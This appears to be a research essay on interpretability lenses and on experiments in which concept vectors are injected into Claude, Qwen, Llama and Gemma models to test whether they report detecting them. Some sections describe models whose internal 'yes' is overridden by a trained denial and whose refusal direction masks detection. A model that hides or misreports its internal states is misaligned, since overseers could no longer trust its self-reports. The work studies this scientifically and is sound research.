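A state with two numbers is enough to see the difference. Let the output step score "spider" by the first number alone, and let the state be (0, 1), where the second number stands for "animal that spins webs". Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. Now suppose that the later layers usually add 0.8 times the second number to the first. Then

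$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 0.8. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts the contrast, the logit lens assumes that a layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. The J-lens needs only a regular route from one to the other.

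The average is also the method's main weakness. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), it is usually taken over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. If the later layers process a conversation about injected thoughts differently from an encyclopedia article, the average may describe them poorly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to reduce the problem by sorting the states at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each cluster. Barez and colleagues add that the J-lens works best within a certain range of layers and, like the other lenses, decodes mostly single tokens.

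The same method doesn't work on every architecture either. Some models pass the text through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that a J-lens aimed at the last pass gave unusable readouts on two such models. The lens worked after the researchers chose a different target.

### Texas in two places

The J-lens also gives directions for editing a layer's state. If $u_w$ is the vector the output step uses to score a word $w$, then $J_\ell^\top u_w$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, raises the word's score most. In the toy example this direction is (1, 0.8), so it includes the second number, which the logit lens ignores. To swap one concept for another, as in the spider-to-ant swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers remove the state's component along the old word's direction and add some multiple of that amount along the new word's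 direction.

Zahedi and colleagues used similar swaps for their city-and-capital questions, and compared the directions from both lenses. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the token "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin, with a probability of 92%, to Sacramento, with 89%. They repeated this with other US cities, and with cities and countries around the world:

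| Edit | US cities: new capital given | World cities: new capital given |
|---|---|---|
| State or country swapped at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City itself swapped | 65% | 85% |
| State or country swapped at the last token, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The US figure of 92% is for 40 pairs of cities. Random edits never produced the new capital.

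An ordinary logit-lens table would usually have missed the information behind the result in the first row. At the city token, the state's name typically entered the logit lens's top five words only at layer 22, whereas the J-lens listed it from layer 7. The successful swaps took place at layer 21, so the model was already relying on that information there.

The last token has the opposite problem. Both lenses list the state there before the capital, but on the Dallas question, swapping the state only made the model answer "California".

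Zahedi and colleagues also copied whole hidden states from the same question asked about Oakland. Copying the city token's state changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying the last token's state changed it from layer 25 onwards. The last token's state clearly mattered by then, but the model didn't use the readable "Texas" in it to find the capital.

Words missing from the J-lens may also still be present. On tasks that asked for an antonym or a French translation, word swaps worked in at most 7% of cases with either lens. Copying the entire state of the new word worked in 80–88%, so the state did contain the information. The J-lens did worst on words with many dictionary meanings, probably because its average keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts.

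Barez and colleagues write that the logit and tuned lenses are mainly for decoding and are largely not useful for interventions. That seems too strong for the logit lens. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to make the last token produce a particular word, adding the logit-lens direction worked on at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The J-lens direction reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30. The logit-lens direction directly promotes the word as output, and the residual stream carries it to the final layer almost unchanged.

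The two lenses assign nearly unrelated directions to the same word in early layers and similar ones near the top. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose from 0.06 at layer 8 to 0.79 at layer 33 of 34. If the 64-layer Qwen model behaves similarly, the choice of lens should matter less for a "yes" at layer 60 than for one in the middle of the model.

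### Equal readouts, unequal effects

Mazaheri used Qwen3.6-27B, another model with 64 layers, to test a version of the assumption that a word with 98% in the table must influence the answer more than a word with 20%.

Each prompt paired four languages with symbols in a list, then gave a short passage in one of those languages. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri then copied in layer 39 activations from a donor run, which had a passage in a different language. If the transfer succeeds, the J-lens should show the donor passage's language, and the answer should change to the symbol paired with that language in the original prompt.

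Mazaheri copied either the whole residual stream, only the output of the attention step, or only one of that step's attention heads. All three moved the donor's language up the readout by similar amounts, 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 powers of ten in rank, or a factor of roughly 40 to 70.

The effects on the answer differed much more. Copying the whole stream raised the donor symbol's lead over the other wrong symbols by 2.56, while copying the two smaller components raised it by only 0.44 and 0.35. In 80 pairs of runs, copying the whole stream switched the answer to the donor's symbol 29 times, copying the attention output did so once, and copying the single head never did.

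Two changes to a state can shift a lens's readout by the same amount but have different effects on the answer, because the lens leaves out part of the state. Suppose a lens reads only the first of two numbers in a state, and the answer on the current prompt moves by 0.3 times the change in the first number plus 0.7 times the change in the second. Changing the state by (1, 0) or by (1, 3) shifts the readout by 1, but the answer moves by 0.3 in the first case and by 2.4 in the second. The J-lens is an average over many prompts, so it can't show how the later layers will use the second number on this prompt.

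Raw scores taken before normalisation are no better as a measure, because they can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Mazaheri points out that one can multiply the residual stream at any layer by a constant and adjust the rest of the network to compute exactly the same function.

Information can also be present when the readout is weak. In a control condition, Mazaheri asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which does not depend on the passage's language. The language ranked lower in the J-lens than when the task required it, although accuracy on the two tasks was the same. A linear classifier trained on the states still identified the language 57.5% of the time, compared with about 9% for the same procedure with shuffled labels.

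The readable part of a state still matters. When Mazaheri removed the J-lens direction for the donor's language from the copied state, the rate of switched answers fell by 19–46%. Removing a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. At least half of the effect remained, so other parts of the state also contributed.

Li and colleagues took the logit-lens direction of the answer and subtracted the component along it up to ten times over. Subtracting it once removes it, so subtracting it ten times leaves a component nine times as large pointing the opposite way. At the setting that changed the answer's probability most, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model switched between right and wrong on 55% of 20 planning problems. Some of the edited runs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction evidently matters to the output, but we can't tell from an edit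 this strong how much the original component contributed.

The same uncertainty applies to the Qwen model's late "yes". The last layers may push towards "no" whatever the stream contains. If so, the "yes" still counts in the final sum, and deleting it would make "no" even more probable. Or the last layers may be reacting to the "yes", in which case deleting it might leave the answer roughly unchanged. The table would show a "yes" close to 100% in both cases, so only an edit at that layer could distinguish them.

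## A yes in the late layers and a no in the answer, October 2025 to February 2026

The yes/no question in the Qwen experiments comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models that first appeared in October 2025. Lindsey wanted to know whether a model's true statements about itself can be based on what is happening inside it. Models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so they can write convincing ones whether or not they match anything inside the model. Planting a known concept in the model gives the experimenter a fact to check its answer against.

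### Injected thoughts in Claude

Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective awareness if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. That influence must run inside the model, because a model that has already written about the sea three times can infer that it is thinking about the sea by reading its own words. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has a certain thought before reporting it, which rules out an urge to say "love" that directly produces the word "love".

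The last condition is the hardest to test, which is why the question is yes/no. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious way of making "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence and says the study doesn't demonstrate such a representation directly.

To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before the line that opened the trial to the end of the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word.

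Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found by searching over both. That layer was roughly two-thirds of the way up the model. The 20% excludes replies that said "yes" but named the wrong concept, so it isn't directly comparable to the probability of a "yes". In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

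Claude might have said "yes" only to get a chance to talk about the concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing name any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

The failures are just as relevant to a hidden "yes". After an "ocean" injection, Claude denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With injections at later layers, it sometimes denied detecting anything, wrote the injected word by accident and then retracted the denial. Lindsey suggests that introspective mechanisms might be active in some of the denials but masked by something else, such as a tendency to refuse, though the replies alone can't show whether this is true.

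### The same question for an open model

In December 2025, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* adapted the test to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose layers outsiders can read, unlike Claude's. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues expanded the work into a paper in February 2026. The researchers add a concept vector at strength 20 in layers 21 to 42 during the opening exchange and remove it before asking the question. In the opening exchange, a user message explains the experiment and a preset reply contains only a pair of braces. A second user message then asks "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", and the researchers read the probabilities for the token after "The answer is".

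A control run uses the same text without the vector, so any difference between the two runs must come from the cached states of the first exchange. This is stricter than Lindsey's procedure, which kept the vector active while Claude answered. The Qwen model writes nothing while the vector is active, so it has no odd words of its own to draw conclusions from.

The strength of 20 is a multiplier, and its meaning depends on the model and how the vector is built. Lindsey's best results came at strengths of 2 and 4, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B.

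The choice of layers was also somewhat arbitrary. Vogel later tried every range, looking for the one that raised "yes" most after a "cat" injection, and settled on layers 18 to 33. With the plain prompt, P(yes) for "cat" then rose from 0.170% to 2.930%. Because Vogel had chosen the range using "cat", "bread" is the fairer test. P(yes) for "bread" rose from 0.170% to 0.592%, a shift of about 1.25 in log-odds, compared with 0.25 for the original range.

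Oddly, the new range made ordinary steering worse. When Vogel asked the steered model what it was thinking about, it no longer mentioned cats or bread. The rise in "yes" therefore doesn't seem to depend on steering making the model much more likely to talk about the concept.

### The answer under the plain prompt

For the main result, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged over nine concepts, with ten separately trained vectors for each. With the plain prompt, P(yes) was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, and "no" was the most likely answer in both cases. The log-odds of "yes" rose from about −6.2 to −5.8, though rounding makes the size of the shift uncertain.

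An experimenter sampling replies would need roughly 39,000 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

The plain prompt already includes the statement that the first exchange contains an injected concept. On injected runs this is true and answers the question almost word for word, yet the model still gives "no" more than 99% of the probability. According to the same message, half the trials are controls, which gives the model some reason to doubt the statement. Even so, a true statement in the prompt about the current run is clearly not always enough to produce a "yes", and a pasted readout would need to affect the answer more than this statement does.

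Not all open models answer "no" with near certainty. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the plain-prompt test on Llama 3.3 70B, injection raised P(yes) by 50.5 percentage points.

### The curves for "yes"

In Qwen, the logit-lens curves show no sign of a "yes" until about layer 48 (Vogel's post puts the start at 46), although the injection ends at layer 42. The gap between the injected and uninjected runs is widest around layers 58 to 62, just before the sharp drop in the last two or three layers.

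The rise begins several layers after the researchers added the vector, and at a position where they never added it. If the vector itself pointed towards "yes" in the output step's coordinates, the lens should show a rise as soon as they added it. The later layers apparently have to compute the "yes" from what they read in the cache.

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, their own summary of the work, that the curve peaks at almost 100% in the best conditions, such as the prompt with the document about introspection. With that document, P(yes) fell from almost 100% at layer 60 to about 40% at the output. Comparing the peak with the plain prompt's 0.3% would mix two different prompts and exaggerate the drop.

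The height of the curve is also not evidence of detection. Vogel's plots have two separate rises. The earlier one, in layers 46 to 52, occurred only in strongly injected runs with a long prompt. The later one, from layer 52 to about layer 61, occurred in every run, though it was smaller in the run with no injection.

A table from a single run can therefore show a substantial "yes" at layer 60 when nobody has injected anything. The evidence for detection is the gap in "yes" between two runs that differ only in the injection. A readout pasted into a prompt normally describes one run and leaves out this comparison, so a model that discounted a high "yes" at layer 60 might be reasoning correctly. A more informative table would also show the same layer from an uninjected run.

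Vogel guesses that the two rises may come from different groups of circuits, an earlier group that responds less readily but more accurately and a later one that responds more readily but also fires without an injection. Vogel also warns that the logit lens can mislead. When Vogel replaced the concept vector with the fine-tuned Qwen variant, or a vector derived from it, the earlier rise was barely visible, but the drop in the final two layers remained.

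Percentages can also exaggerate how much the last layers erase. Suppose "yes" stands at 70% at layer 60 in the uninjected run and at 95% in the injected one, and the remaining layers lower the log-odds by 7 in both:

| Invented example | No injection | Injection | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 60 | 70% | 95% | 25 | 2.1 |
| Output | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

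A uniform push towards "no" would make the two probability curves fall together and almost merge near zero, but the gap between them in log-odds would stay the same. Anyone reading the replies would miss the difference, though the model would still keep all of it. Erasure would shrink the log-odds gap. The published curves show probabilities, so they don't cleanly separate the two cases. The plain prompt's final gap of about 0.4 is small, but it is hard to tell whether it was larger at layer 60, because the values are hard to judge from a curve near 0% or 100%.

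Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found the late drop in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report a similar pattern in the much larger Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

### Which concept was it?

A "yes" might mean just that something seemed unusual. To test whether the states also contain information about the particular concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus "no injection", and asked for the number of the one they had injected. They used five shuffled orders of the list for each trial and averaged the results. They read the probabilities of the digits at each layer with the logit lens, discarded the one for "no injection" and rescaled the other nine to add up to 100%.

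Injecting "love" might simply make words about love more likely. Shuffling the list keeps this from helping the model pick the right digit, because the digit for "love" changes from one list to the next.

They scored the results by mutual information, which measures how much the prediction depends on the injected concept:

$$I = H(\text{predicted}) - H(\text{predicted} \mid \text{injected})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the prediction before we know which concept the researchers injected, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. A model that always chose "programming" would score zero, because knowing the injected concept wouldn't help predict its choice. With nine equally frequent concepts, a model that identified every one correctly would score $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits.

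The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, and the worst reached 0.52. A model that always narrowed the nine concepts to the right group of three, then guessed within it, would score $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

The errors in practice are much less even than that. The prompt with the accurate description and the document about introspection scored 1.05 bits at layer 62. These are some of its results:

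| Injected concept | Probability of the correct choice | Average probability of that choice over all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" and "truth" account for three-quarters of all predictions, so their near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. "Love" is a better example of concept-specific information. The model chose it only 39% of the time when it was the correct answer, but that is eight times its average rate. Over all nine concepts, the correct choice received about 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

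Identification is only loosely related to the yes/no answer. In Vogel's experiments, "cat" had a clear effect on the yes/no answer, yet the list test almost never identified "cats". Across the 24 prompts, those that made Qwen-32B more sensitive to an injection also tended to give higher mutual information (correlation 0.68), but the highest mutual information came from prompts on which its yes/no answers were no better than chance. The correlation was weak in the two larger models (0.23 and 0.19) and not statistically significant in either.

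Even a correct choice doesn't show that the model recognised an injection. The vector leaves traces in the cache, and the model may match those traces to the list much as it would match a topic mentioned earlier in the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such results show only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and call their finding "concept-specific intervention reporting". They don't claim to have met Lindsey's last condition, that the model represents the thought as its own.

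The layer curve for concept identification resembles the one for "yes". Mutual information peaks at layers 61 to 62 and falls sharply in the last two. A general push towards "no" can't easily explain this late drop. If the last layers merely raised the probability of the "no injection" option, discarding that option and rescaling the rest would largely cancel the effect. The last layers must also change the balance among the nine digits. They may be removing information about the concept, or they may just be flattening the probabilities or shifting them towards one digit regardless of the concept. Flattening or shifting would lower the score even if the information remained in the state.

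### Why the "yes" drops

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three possible causes for the late drop but tested none of them. Vogel's warning about the logit lens suggests a fourth possibility, that the drop is partly an artefact of the readout.

The most popular explanation is trained denial. After a chat model learns to predict text, post-training rewards some kinds of answers over others. If raters penalised claims to unusual powers or self-awareness, the model may have learned to answer "no" to questions like this one, whatever its earlier layers contain.

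The best evidence for this comes from another model, Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the computations of its MLPs into small components called features and picked out the 200 that pushed most strongly towards "No". The most important of these, in layer 45, is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as an injection gets stronger. So Gemma answers "no" by default, and an injection can switch that default off.

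To test whether these features matter, the researchers reset them to their no-injection values during runs with an injection. As they reset more features, the rate at which Gemma reported an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The layer-45 feature's characteristic response was much weaker in the base model, the version before post-training, so the response seems to have developed during post-training.

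That supports a learned "no", but doesn't quite fit the idea that post-training covered up an existing ability. The base model reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one, so its answers didn't distinguish the two. Post-training therefore gave Gemma both the default "no" and the ability to depart from it when there was an injection. Lindsey similarly found that no base model succeeded more often than it raised false alarms. There is also some sign of covering up. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from the post-trained model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

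The comparison with Qwen is also loose. Layer 45 of 62 is about 73% of the way up Gemma. The same depth in Qwen is layer 46 or 47, where "yes" begins to rise, but the drop in Qwen comes at the very end. Gemma has other features of the same kind up to layer 61, so a later one could have a counterpart in Qwen's last layers, but nobody has shown that one does.

Pretraining could produce a "no" even if raters had no influence. Most training text describes AI systems as lacking access to their own workings, or doesn't mention the idea, so "yes, I detect an injected thought" may be an improbable continuation. A good test would be to run the same protocol on the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. If it showed the same drop, post-training wouldn't be needed to explain it. Gemma's base model had a 42% false alarm rate, which doesn't suggest that pretraining alone produces a strong "no", but it is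 a different model with a different prompt format.

Late layers might also default to "no" whenever a prompt is unlike anything in training, which would have nothing to do with introspection. In that case, the same drop should appear for other strange questions, including some whose correct answer is "yes". This explanation fits the uninjected runs, where "yes" also rises late and then ends near zero, so the drop doesn't require an injection.

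The final possibility is that the lens overstates the "yes" at layer 60. It may be biased towards "yes" at that depth on any question ending in "The answer is", especially because the curves count the ambiguous 是 as "yes". This bias would produce a high "yes" followed by a drop even on ordinary questions. It would explain the height of both curves much better than the gap between them, because both runs use the same lens.

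These explanations can both be true, but they lead to different predictions about a pasted table. If training has made a model deny any claim about its inner workings, it might reject the table too. If the "yes" is mostly an artefact, the number in the table is computed correctly but is weak evidence of what the model had worked out, and "no" may be the better answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't intervene on the components behind the drop, so their curves show where it happens but not why.

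## How text in the prompt moves the answer, whether or not it is true

None of the prompts in the Qwen experiments contained a readout. The texts that made "yes" more likely were general documents, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a pasted readout table. But they show how far text can shift the answer, and whether the text has to be true to shift it.

The most effective document with the plain question was the informative one, the passage on attention that quotes the abstract of Lindsey's study. It begins "You may have heard that you are unable to introspect, but this is incorrect." It gives the number of routes information can take across $m$ layers and $n$ positions as $\binom{m+n}{n}$, which is six for two layers and two positions. The document is broadly accurate, although a large number of routes doesn't show that anything useful travels along them. Its effect is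 hard to interpret because it both explains a mechanism and flatly contradicts the model's likely denial.

### "Cat" under four prompts

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* tests the same "cat" vector with four versions of the prompt. One has no document, and another has the informative document. In a third, Vogel replaced the document with the same number of tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The fourth keeps the document but describes where the injection happens differently. The post gives percentages, and the log-odds are calculated from them.

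| Prompt | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), "cat" injected | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% | 0.522% | −6.50 → −5.25 | +1.25 |
| Informative document | 0.757% | 53.125% | −4.88 → +0.13 | +5.00 |
| Document, wrong injection site | 3.296% | 22.266% | −3.38 → −1.25 | +2.13 |
| Filler text | 0.020% | 4.199% | −8.52 → −3.13 | +5.39 |

In percentages, filler looks weak next to the document, and Vogel concluded that the document's effect was not solely due to its length. In log-odds, however, the injection moved the answer slightly further with filler than with the document. The two prompts differ mainly in their log-odds before the injection: compared with the plain prompt, filler lowered them by about 2 and the document raised them by 1.6. The prompts were therefore 3.6 apart before the injection and 3.3 apart after it.

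Meaningless text made the answer as responsive to the injection as accurate text did. The accurate text also made "yes" more likely, whether or not anything had been injected. These results cover a single concept and a single vector, so they may not hold more widely.

The wrong-site prompt came about by accident while Vogel was debugging the code. The usual prompt locates the injection in "this message and the next, prefilled message", while the wrong-site prompt locates it "between brackets in the next, prefilled message". The injection covered both messages, including the brackets, so the second description is true but incomplete, although Vogel calls it false.

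Changing that one sentence reduced the effect of "cat" from 5.0 to 2.1. A different starting point can't explain this, because the wrong-site prompt started closer to "yes". From there, a shift of 5.0 would have taken P(yes) to about 84%, but it reached only 22%. This is the post's best evidence that the answer depends on what the prompt says about the current run. It is less clear whether the sentence's accuracy made the difference, because the altered sentence also fits the later question differently. That question is about "your previous message", which is the message with the brackets. Testing the effect of accuracy would take several true and several false sentences.

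### More tokens to inject over

The document may also help by being long. Vogel injected the vector across the user message, which includes the document, so a longer document adds more positions that carry the injection. The question's tokens attend to those positions, and meaningless filler would work as well as an explanation for this purpose.

Other results in the post let us check how much the document adds for different interventions, including results from the better layer range that Vogel found later and from experiments with a fine-tuned variant of the model.

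| Intervention during the first exchange | Shift, no document | Shift with document | Added by document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat", layers 21–42 | +1.25 | +5.00 | +3.75 |
| "Bread", layers 21–42 | +0.25 | +3.50 | +3.25 |
| "Cat", layers 18–33 | +2.88 | +7.13 | +4.25 |
| "Bread", layers 18–33 | +1.25 | +6.00 | +4.75 |
| Vector derived from the variant | +1.38 | +2.00 | +0.62 |
| Variant processes the exchange | +1.75 | +2.13 | +0.37 |

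With the concept vectors, the document added between 3.25 and 4.75, even though the shifts without it ranged from 0.25 to 2.88. In the better layer range, it made "yes" the most likely answer for both concepts, with probabilities of 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread".

The document barely helped with the variant or the vector derived from it. Vogel reports the same lift in these cases, and the percentages did rise. For the variant, the gap between the two runs grew from 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points. But more than half of that growth comes from the higher starting percentage with the document, where the same shift in log-odds produces a larger change in percentage points.

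All six interventions had the same extra tokens to act on, so if length were the whole explanation, the document should probably have helped more in the last two rows. Perhaps it didn't because it discusses injected concepts, and a change in the model's general character isn't obviously one. Or the variant may leave a different kind of trace, one that doesn't build up over a longer text.

### Nine concepts and a baseline that doesn't match

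In the nine-concept averages of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injection raised P(yes) from 0.8% to 39.9% with the informative document, a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. With filler, it raised P(yes) from 0.8% to 4.8%, a shift of about 1.8, according to the chart description in vgel and colleagues. On these figures, the informative document makes the answer far more responsive to injection than filler does, contrary to the "cat" result.

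The 0.8% for filler is doubtful, though. Without an injection, P(yes) should depend only on the prompt, so the blog post's baselines should match the averages. They do for the plain prompt (0.150% and 0.2%) and the informative document (0.757% and 0.8%), but for what looks like the same filler prompt, the post gives 0.020%, a fortieth of 0.8%.

Vogel's baselines for the other two prompts changed by only about 0.125 in log-odds when the post repeated them for the new layer range, whereas the filler baselines differ by 3.7. If the 0.020% is correct, filler's average shift is about 5.5, which is larger than the informative document's. The prompts may have differed in some detail, or one of the numbers may be wrong. A single uninjected run of the public code could settle this. For now, the averages show that the informative document leads to a much higher P(yes) than filler, but not that it makes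 the answer more responsive to an injection.

Another document, a poetic text about salience written by Claude Opus 4.5, raised P(yes) from 0.2% with the plain prompt to 46.9%, without any injection. The increase, about 6 in log-odds, was larger than the informative document and an injection produced together. The text encourages the reader to trust whatever stands out, but it contains no measurement of the model and no explanation of how attention stores earlier states.

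When the researchers injected a concept as well, P(yes) fell to 30.2%. The poetic text therefore produced many false claims of an injection and made true ones less common. This is a reason not to judge the effect of pasting in a table only by whether P(yes) rises.

### Four descriptions and six documents

The full experiment uses 24 prompts, which combine four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document. The correct description is that the researcher injects concepts into the model's activations, and the incorrect one is that the researcher fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. A vague version refers to making a concept "more salient" without explaining how, and a poetic version includes a question about whether anything is "echoing".

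The six options are the informative text, the filler, the poetic text, an upbeat passage about gardening, a history of introspection in human psychology, and no document. The five documents have about the same number of tokens, so that length alone doesn't distinguish them.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})\right]$$

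A model that gives the same answer in both cases scores 50%. Given the poetic text with the correct description, the model scores about 42%, because it becomes less likely to answer "yes" when it should become more likely to.

| Description | No document | Informative document | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.1% | 70% | at most 57% |
| Incorrect | about 52% | 84% | at most 61% |
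| Vague | 68% | between 72% and 84% | between 72% and 84%, filler highest |

With the correct and incorrect descriptions, the informative document helped more than any other. The gardening text was just as cheerful and the psychology text was also about introspection, so neither tone nor topic seems to explain the informative document's advantage. With the vague description, every document helped, and meaningless filler helped most.

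Describing the intervention truthfully did not raise the score. With the informative document, the false description scored 14 points higher than the true one. The right answer to "Do you detect finetuning" was "no" in both runs, since the researchers had fine-tuned nothing, but the scoring counts "yes" as correct whenever there was an injection. A high score therefore means the answer follows the injection, even if it is false as worded.

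The descriptions also come with different questions. The question in the vague prompt is "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" A model could truthfully answer "yes" without any injection, and that "yes" is a much weaker claim than saying it detected an injected thought. A difference in answers between descriptions could therefore come from the information, the question, or both. Comparing documents under the same description is closer to the pasted-table experiment, which keeps the question fixed.

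Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two reasons why the vague question does so well. Mentioning injected thoughts may trigger a learned denial that the vague wording avoids. The model may also have better access to what is prominent in its current state than to what someone did to its activations. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

False or vague text can also help the model identify the concept. With the correct description, the informative document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, but the top score, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt that combined the poetic description with the history of human introspection. With that prompt, the model picked "death" 89% of the time when it was the right answer, compared with about 6% for the correct description and the informative document.

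### How much the starting point matters

Balanced accuracy is calculated from probabilities, so it depends heavily on how close the model was to "yes" before the injection, a problem that *Introspection or entropy?* raises for probability-based controls in general. Suppose an injection always adds 4 to the log-odds and a prompt changes only the starting point:

| Log-odds without injection | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), injection | Balanced accuracy |
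|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 51% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 27% | 63% |
| −2 | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| +1 | 73% | 99% | 63% |

A prompt could therefore raise accuracy from 51% to 88% without making the model any better at telling the two runs apart. It could do this by shifting the balance between yes and no to a point where the existing difference between the runs changes the answer.

This may be part of what happened with the vague question. With an ideal starting point, a shift of only about 3.3 is enough to score 84%. The correct description with the informative document produced a larger shift, 4.4, but scored 70% because it started from 0.8%. So although filler with the vague question scored higher, it may make the model less responsive to an injection than the informative document does.

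The starting point can't fully explain the effects. The wrong-site prompt started nearer to "yes" than the usual prompt but had a smaller effect in percentage points. With the poetic text, the injection pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

### The same documents in larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the 24 prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with three vectors per concept. With the correct description and no document, Llama scored 75.2%. Adding the informative document reduced this to 37.9%, mainly because false positives rose to 97%. The last two figures imply that P(yes) with an injection was about 73%, so Llama was less likely to claim an injection when there was one than when there was none.

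The document is equally accurate for Llama and Qwen, since both store keys and values in the same way. But here, a broadly true text led the model to make a false claim almost every time.

Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the informative document, but it did well with most of the others too. Under the correct and incorrect descriptions, it scored above 80% on most prompts with a document. Its highest score, 96.6%, came with the prompt that combined the false claim about fine-tuning with the poetic text. The poetic text had pushed the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy below chance under the correct description.

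These reversals make it risky to predict one model's response to a pasted table from another's. A rise in "yes" answers on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alone would be weak evidence about how Llama would respond.

### Knowledge, permission or something else

The blog post treats accuracy as important and cites the weaker result for the wrong injection site as further evidence of real introspection. It suggests that the document helps the model introspect, or at least makes it less likely to hide the ability, but acknowledges that the extra length may help.

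The later work puts less weight on accuracy. vgel and colleagues write that helpful information "need not necessarily be straightforwardly true", and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concluded from the larger grid that framing matters more than a correct account of the mechanism. In the abstract on the ICML conference site, they credit "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", but in the abstract of the paper's latest version, they refer instead to a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

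If the document worked by supplying knowledge, its truth should matter. The wrong-site result fits this, but the success of the false fine-tuning description doesn't. The model also couldn't write out how the document applied to its own case before answering, so it could use the information only while computing a single token. None of the six document options is a confident but false account of how models work, which would be the natural comparison for testing whether truth matters.

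Permission to say "yes" explains Llama's behaviour better. A text that rejects the usual denial could make a model claim injections whether or not there were any. In the smaller Qwen model, though, the document raised the "cat" log-odds by only 1.6 without an injection, and it increased the effect of the injection by another 3.75. A general push towards "yes" can't account for the 3.75. Permission might instead weaken a denial that normally masks the injection, much as removing the refusal direction in Gemma raised detection far more than false alarms. But lorem ipsum filler, which contains no such permission, increased the effect of the "cat" injection at least as much.

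For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most plausible reading is that both the length and the content of the text matter. Length probably accounts for a good part of the greater response to concept vectors, while content affects how close the model is to "yes" before the injection and sometimes how it responds to the injection. The filler discrepancy leaves the size of each effect uncertain. A simple way to separate them would be to put the document in an earlier message and begin the injection after it, so that the model has the same information but no additional injected tokens.

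If the experimenter pastes a readout after the states it describes, the vector is already gone, so the readout's tokens don't carry the injection. Any part of the document's effect that came from extra injected tokens would be missing, and the readout could change the answer only through its content. If it raised the starting point by 1.6, as the informative document did, and did nothing else, P(yes) under the plain prompt would still be below 1% without an injection and about 2.6% with "cat" injected.

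## Null results and a general drift towards yes

Adding a strong vector to a model's activations disturbs all of the model's later computation. A model that was almost certain of its "no" may become less certain, which makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. If so, a "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is not evidence that the model detected one.

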